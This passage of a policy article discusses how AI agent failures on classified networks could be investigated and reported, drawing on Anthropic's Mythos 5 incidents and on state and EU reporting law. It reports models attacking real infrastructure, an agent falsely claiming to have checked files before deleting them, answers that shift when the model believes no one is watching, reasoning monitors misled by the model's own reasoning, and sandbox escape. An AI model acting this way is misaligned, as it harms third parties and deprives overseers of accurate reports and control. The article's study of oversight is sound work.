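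Anthropic identified all three incidents by July 24, contacted the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

The first search missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from its own tests, training and other internal work, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. It found no other case as serious.

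| Step | What Anthropic did | Inside a classified enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Find the incidents | Searched its own transcripts | Only the agency or its contractors could search, and only if they had kept logs |
| Work out the cause | Replayed runs with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity | Possible if the agency let cleared specialists use the weights and logs there |
| Tell those affected | Contacted the organisations | The agency could tell other cleared offices, but often not outsiders |
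| Bring in an outside investigator | Gave METR access to transcripts and staff | Investigators would need clearances and the agency's agreement |
| Change later models | Revised its monitoring and training | Possible if the agency released a useful description |
| Publish | Released its findings and one transcript | The agency would first have to clear the material for release |

All of these steps would still be physically possible in an enclave. The agency would control all of them except the changes to training, which the provider could make only if it knew what to change.

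The events that led to these discoveries would also be hard to reproduce in secret. Anthropic looked for incidents because a competitor had published an embarrassing report, and it found the fourth while preparing material for outsiders. If one intelligence agency discovered that its AI agent had misreported a deletion, a second agency using the same model would have no reason to check its own folders unless somebody told it about the failure.

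### Why a short explanation might be wrong

Access to the full transcripts changed Anthropic's account of its own incidents. In July, it described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On that account, the models had attacked real systems mainly because of a false statement in the prompt that everything was simulated.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models showed two forms of misalignment: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they kept pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when that evidence was unambiguous.

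An agency investigating the deleted messages could make the mistake Anthropic made in July. If the agent's record contained a sentence such as "these files are identical", an investigator could conclude that the agent had made an honest error. Questioning the agent afterwards might not help much. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about whether its actions could have done harm, and admitted more readily that they could have when told that no outside observer would see the answers.

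Automated monitoring can fail in the same way. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. On this evidence, the agency would do better to check the agent's claims against the files themselves than to rely on a second model that reads the agent's explanation.

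### Could the provider train on the lesson?

The cause of a false report may lie in training that the agency has never seen. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that flawed training tasks, particularly those a model can pass only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In the spring, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' infrastructure.

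So the agency would know about the deleted messages, but only the provider could repair the training, and it might not know about them. Cleared engineers working beside the users could partly solve this problem. Without them, even a brief description of the failure might help. If Anthropic learned that an agent with permission to delete files had falsely claimed to have made a comparison, Anthropic could look for training tasks that reward claims of success without checking the work.

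The provider probably wouldn't need the intercepts to try to reproduce the failure. Anthropic built simulations that drew on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, using details OpenAI had made public. Anthropic could similarly fill a folder with invented messages and see whether its models deleted the wrong ones. But a simulation may leave out whatever caused the original failure, and Anthropic is cautious about how far its results apply to real systems.

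### State reporting laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term covers four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
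- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm;
- a developer or user loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The deleted messages wouldn't count. Nobody died, and a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The agent deceived the analyst, not the developer. An OpenAI model might come closer to the last definition, because OpenAI says it runs its own safety software in the enclave, which an agent could mislead. Even then, a lost folder would not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

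OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows how high the reporting threshold in California's AI law is. A state official told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that no law in force required the company to tell the public. If an attack on another company's servers didn't require a report, an intelligence agency's missing messages wouldn't either.

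Even a worse failure on a classified network might go unreported. SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The clause on losing control of a model has no such exclusion, so if an agent escaped its operators' control and injured someone, the incident could be reportable even during a lawful operation. But the reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and it may never do so if it can't see how an agency uses its model.

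The law also does not apply if it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal body and the developer. A confidentiality clause in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon could therefore prevent a report. This exception might not apply when Anthropic supplies a model through Palantir, because Anthropic's contract is then with Palantir.

The distinction hardly matters for classified information, because federal secrecy law overrides a state reporting duty. One federal statute makes it a crime to give unauthorized people classified information about intercepted communications. SB 53 lists only four items for a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A company could perhaps write such a report without classified information, but it would need the government to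 agree that the report contained none.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines incidents the same way and has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that separate state rules are in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law.

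New York law has no exception for federal contracts. That could matter on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, where a contract might require silence about an incident that involved no classified information. On a Top Secret network, the company would still have to obey federal secrecy law.

The public would learn little under either law. Both exempt individual reports from public records requests. California will publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028, but both states must leave out anything that would compromise national security.

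California's rules may become stricter. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A broader definition of an incident would cover more failures on ordinary networks, but a state can't order a company to reveal federal secrets.

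### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The deletion of the messages would probably not qualify unless someone could show that it had caused one of those harms.

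The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exclusion covers systems, while the duties for general-purpose models apply to models that a company places on the European market, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude Gov there. If an American agency ran the same weights that Europeans use, a regulator in Brussels could argue with some force that a failure in the classified network revealed a danger in the European product. But the company still couldn't lawfully give a foreign regulator classified American information.

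### What the companies' safety frameworks cover

Large developers publish frameworks that explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. SB 53 now requires these frameworks and penalises developers that don't follow their own. Each framework must cover the developer's frontier models and how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, and the law makes no general exception for models sold to governments.

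The law also requires developers to publish a report whenever they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Read literally, this would include a new version of Claude Gov that Anthropic supplied to a contractor, if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic could redact information to protect national security, but would have to describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allowed.

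A system card can serve as this report, but no government edition appears to have a public one. The models may fall below the computing threshold, or the companies may think the reports on their public models are enough. A federal contract could also forbid publication.

Anthropic and xAI have at least considered giving some customers less restricted models. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed this for "trusted users" if other controls gave equivalent assurance, and listed monitoring, retained logs and incident response as possible controls. On a classified network, the agency or its contractors would have to supply most of these. xAI's 2025 risk framework raised the possibility of reserving a model's full functionality for trusted parties, including government agencies.

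No provider appears to have published a risk report that assesses its model on a classified network. Anthropic says its August 2026 Risk Report describes how it monitors coding agents inside the company. That is useful evidence about Anthropic's own computers, but readers can learn little from it about an agent whose logs Anthropic can't read. A provider also has a reason not to promise more. If its framework committed it to investigating every incident on a classified network and an agency refused it access, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that commitment.

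### The school in Minab

The strongest real case is an air strike in which Claude's role, if any, is still unknown. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The day before, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Claude, but the military was still using it. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that the command running the war had used Anthropic's models for tasks including "target identification".

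Maven, Palantir's targeting system, reportedly ran Claude at the time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, although many teams would have worked in parallel and planners may have approved some targets long before. The pace makes it plausible that people checked some targets hastily, but it doesn't show that the school was one of them.

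American officials cited in press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Each explanation would require a different fix. If somebody gave Maven an old image that showed a military building, even a perfectly accurate model could have repeated the error. If Claude summarised a file and left out a warning about children, Anthropic would have a fault it could try to correct through training. "AI" could also refer to the software in Maven that recognises objects in images, with no language model involved.

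Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company knows Maven better than almost anyone outside the military, but it also has an interest in clearing its software. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, nearly nine months after the strike.

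The strike killed children at a school, and the military was using Claude in the war, but it isn't established that Claude helped choose the school or that any software caused the mistake. An investigator with access to the target file could probably settle much of this by checking the date of the images, who approved the target and what any model had written about it. Those records would be far better evidence than statements from the companies and unnamed officials.

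The death toll in this case was more than twice the number in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but Anthropic would probably have had nothing to report under the state law even if Claude was involved. The relevant part of the definition concerns a model that acts without meaningful human oversight, and Amodei says a human decides. The exclusion for lawful federal activity might also apply, since a strike made by honest mistake doesn't necessarily break the law of war. Most importantly, a company hasn't discovered an incident if it doesn't know whether the military used its model.

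### Telling the provider without telling an enemy

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that federal agencies share known AI vulnerabilities with private companies, using existing cybersecurity channels where possible. It is unclear whether any agency has done this with a fault found on a classified network. The reporting programme in the House's 2027 defence bill would collect reports of incidents inside the Pentagon, which would help offices there learn from each other but wouldn't by itself inform the provider.

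Such a channel would have precedents. The Pentagon has exchanged information about cyber threats, some of it classified, with defence contractors for well over a decade. The White House shares its framework for testing advanced models only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). An incident report could go to a provider's cleared staff in the same restricted way, with a shorter unclassified version for the people who train the model.

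For the deleted messages, the unclassified version might state only which version of the model was used, that it had permission to delete files, and that it falsely claimed to have compared them in full. A security officer could review that in a few minutes. The agency could add a test folder of invented messages that produced the same failure. It should not use lightly edited intercepts, because models sometimes reproduce their training data, and one trained on the intercepts might repeat a secret to a member of the public.

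Even a short report is risky because it reveals that an American agency uses a particular model and that the model fails in a particular way. A foreign spy inside the provider could pass this on, and an enemy might then try to trigger the failure by planting misleading text in messages it expects the agency to intercept. A collection of reports would be more valuable to a spy than a single one, so the provider would have to protect the collection much as it protects the model's weights.

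Officials may also hesitate to report failures that make them look careless. Aviation addresses this by letting pilots send confidential safety reports to NASA instead of the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A cleared organisation outside the reporting agency could do the same for AI incidents, although the details that identify an intelligence operation would be harder to remove than a pilot's name.

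The most awkward objection is that an agency might want to keep a fault secret to exploit it. A phrase that makes an American model misreport its work may also work against a foreign government that uses the model. The United States already has a procedure for deciding whether to tell a software company about a security flaw or keep it for spying, but it is unclear whether officials would apply that procedure to a model's behaviour. Telling the provider seems the better choice when American agencies rely on the same model, because an enemy who found the phrase could use it against them.
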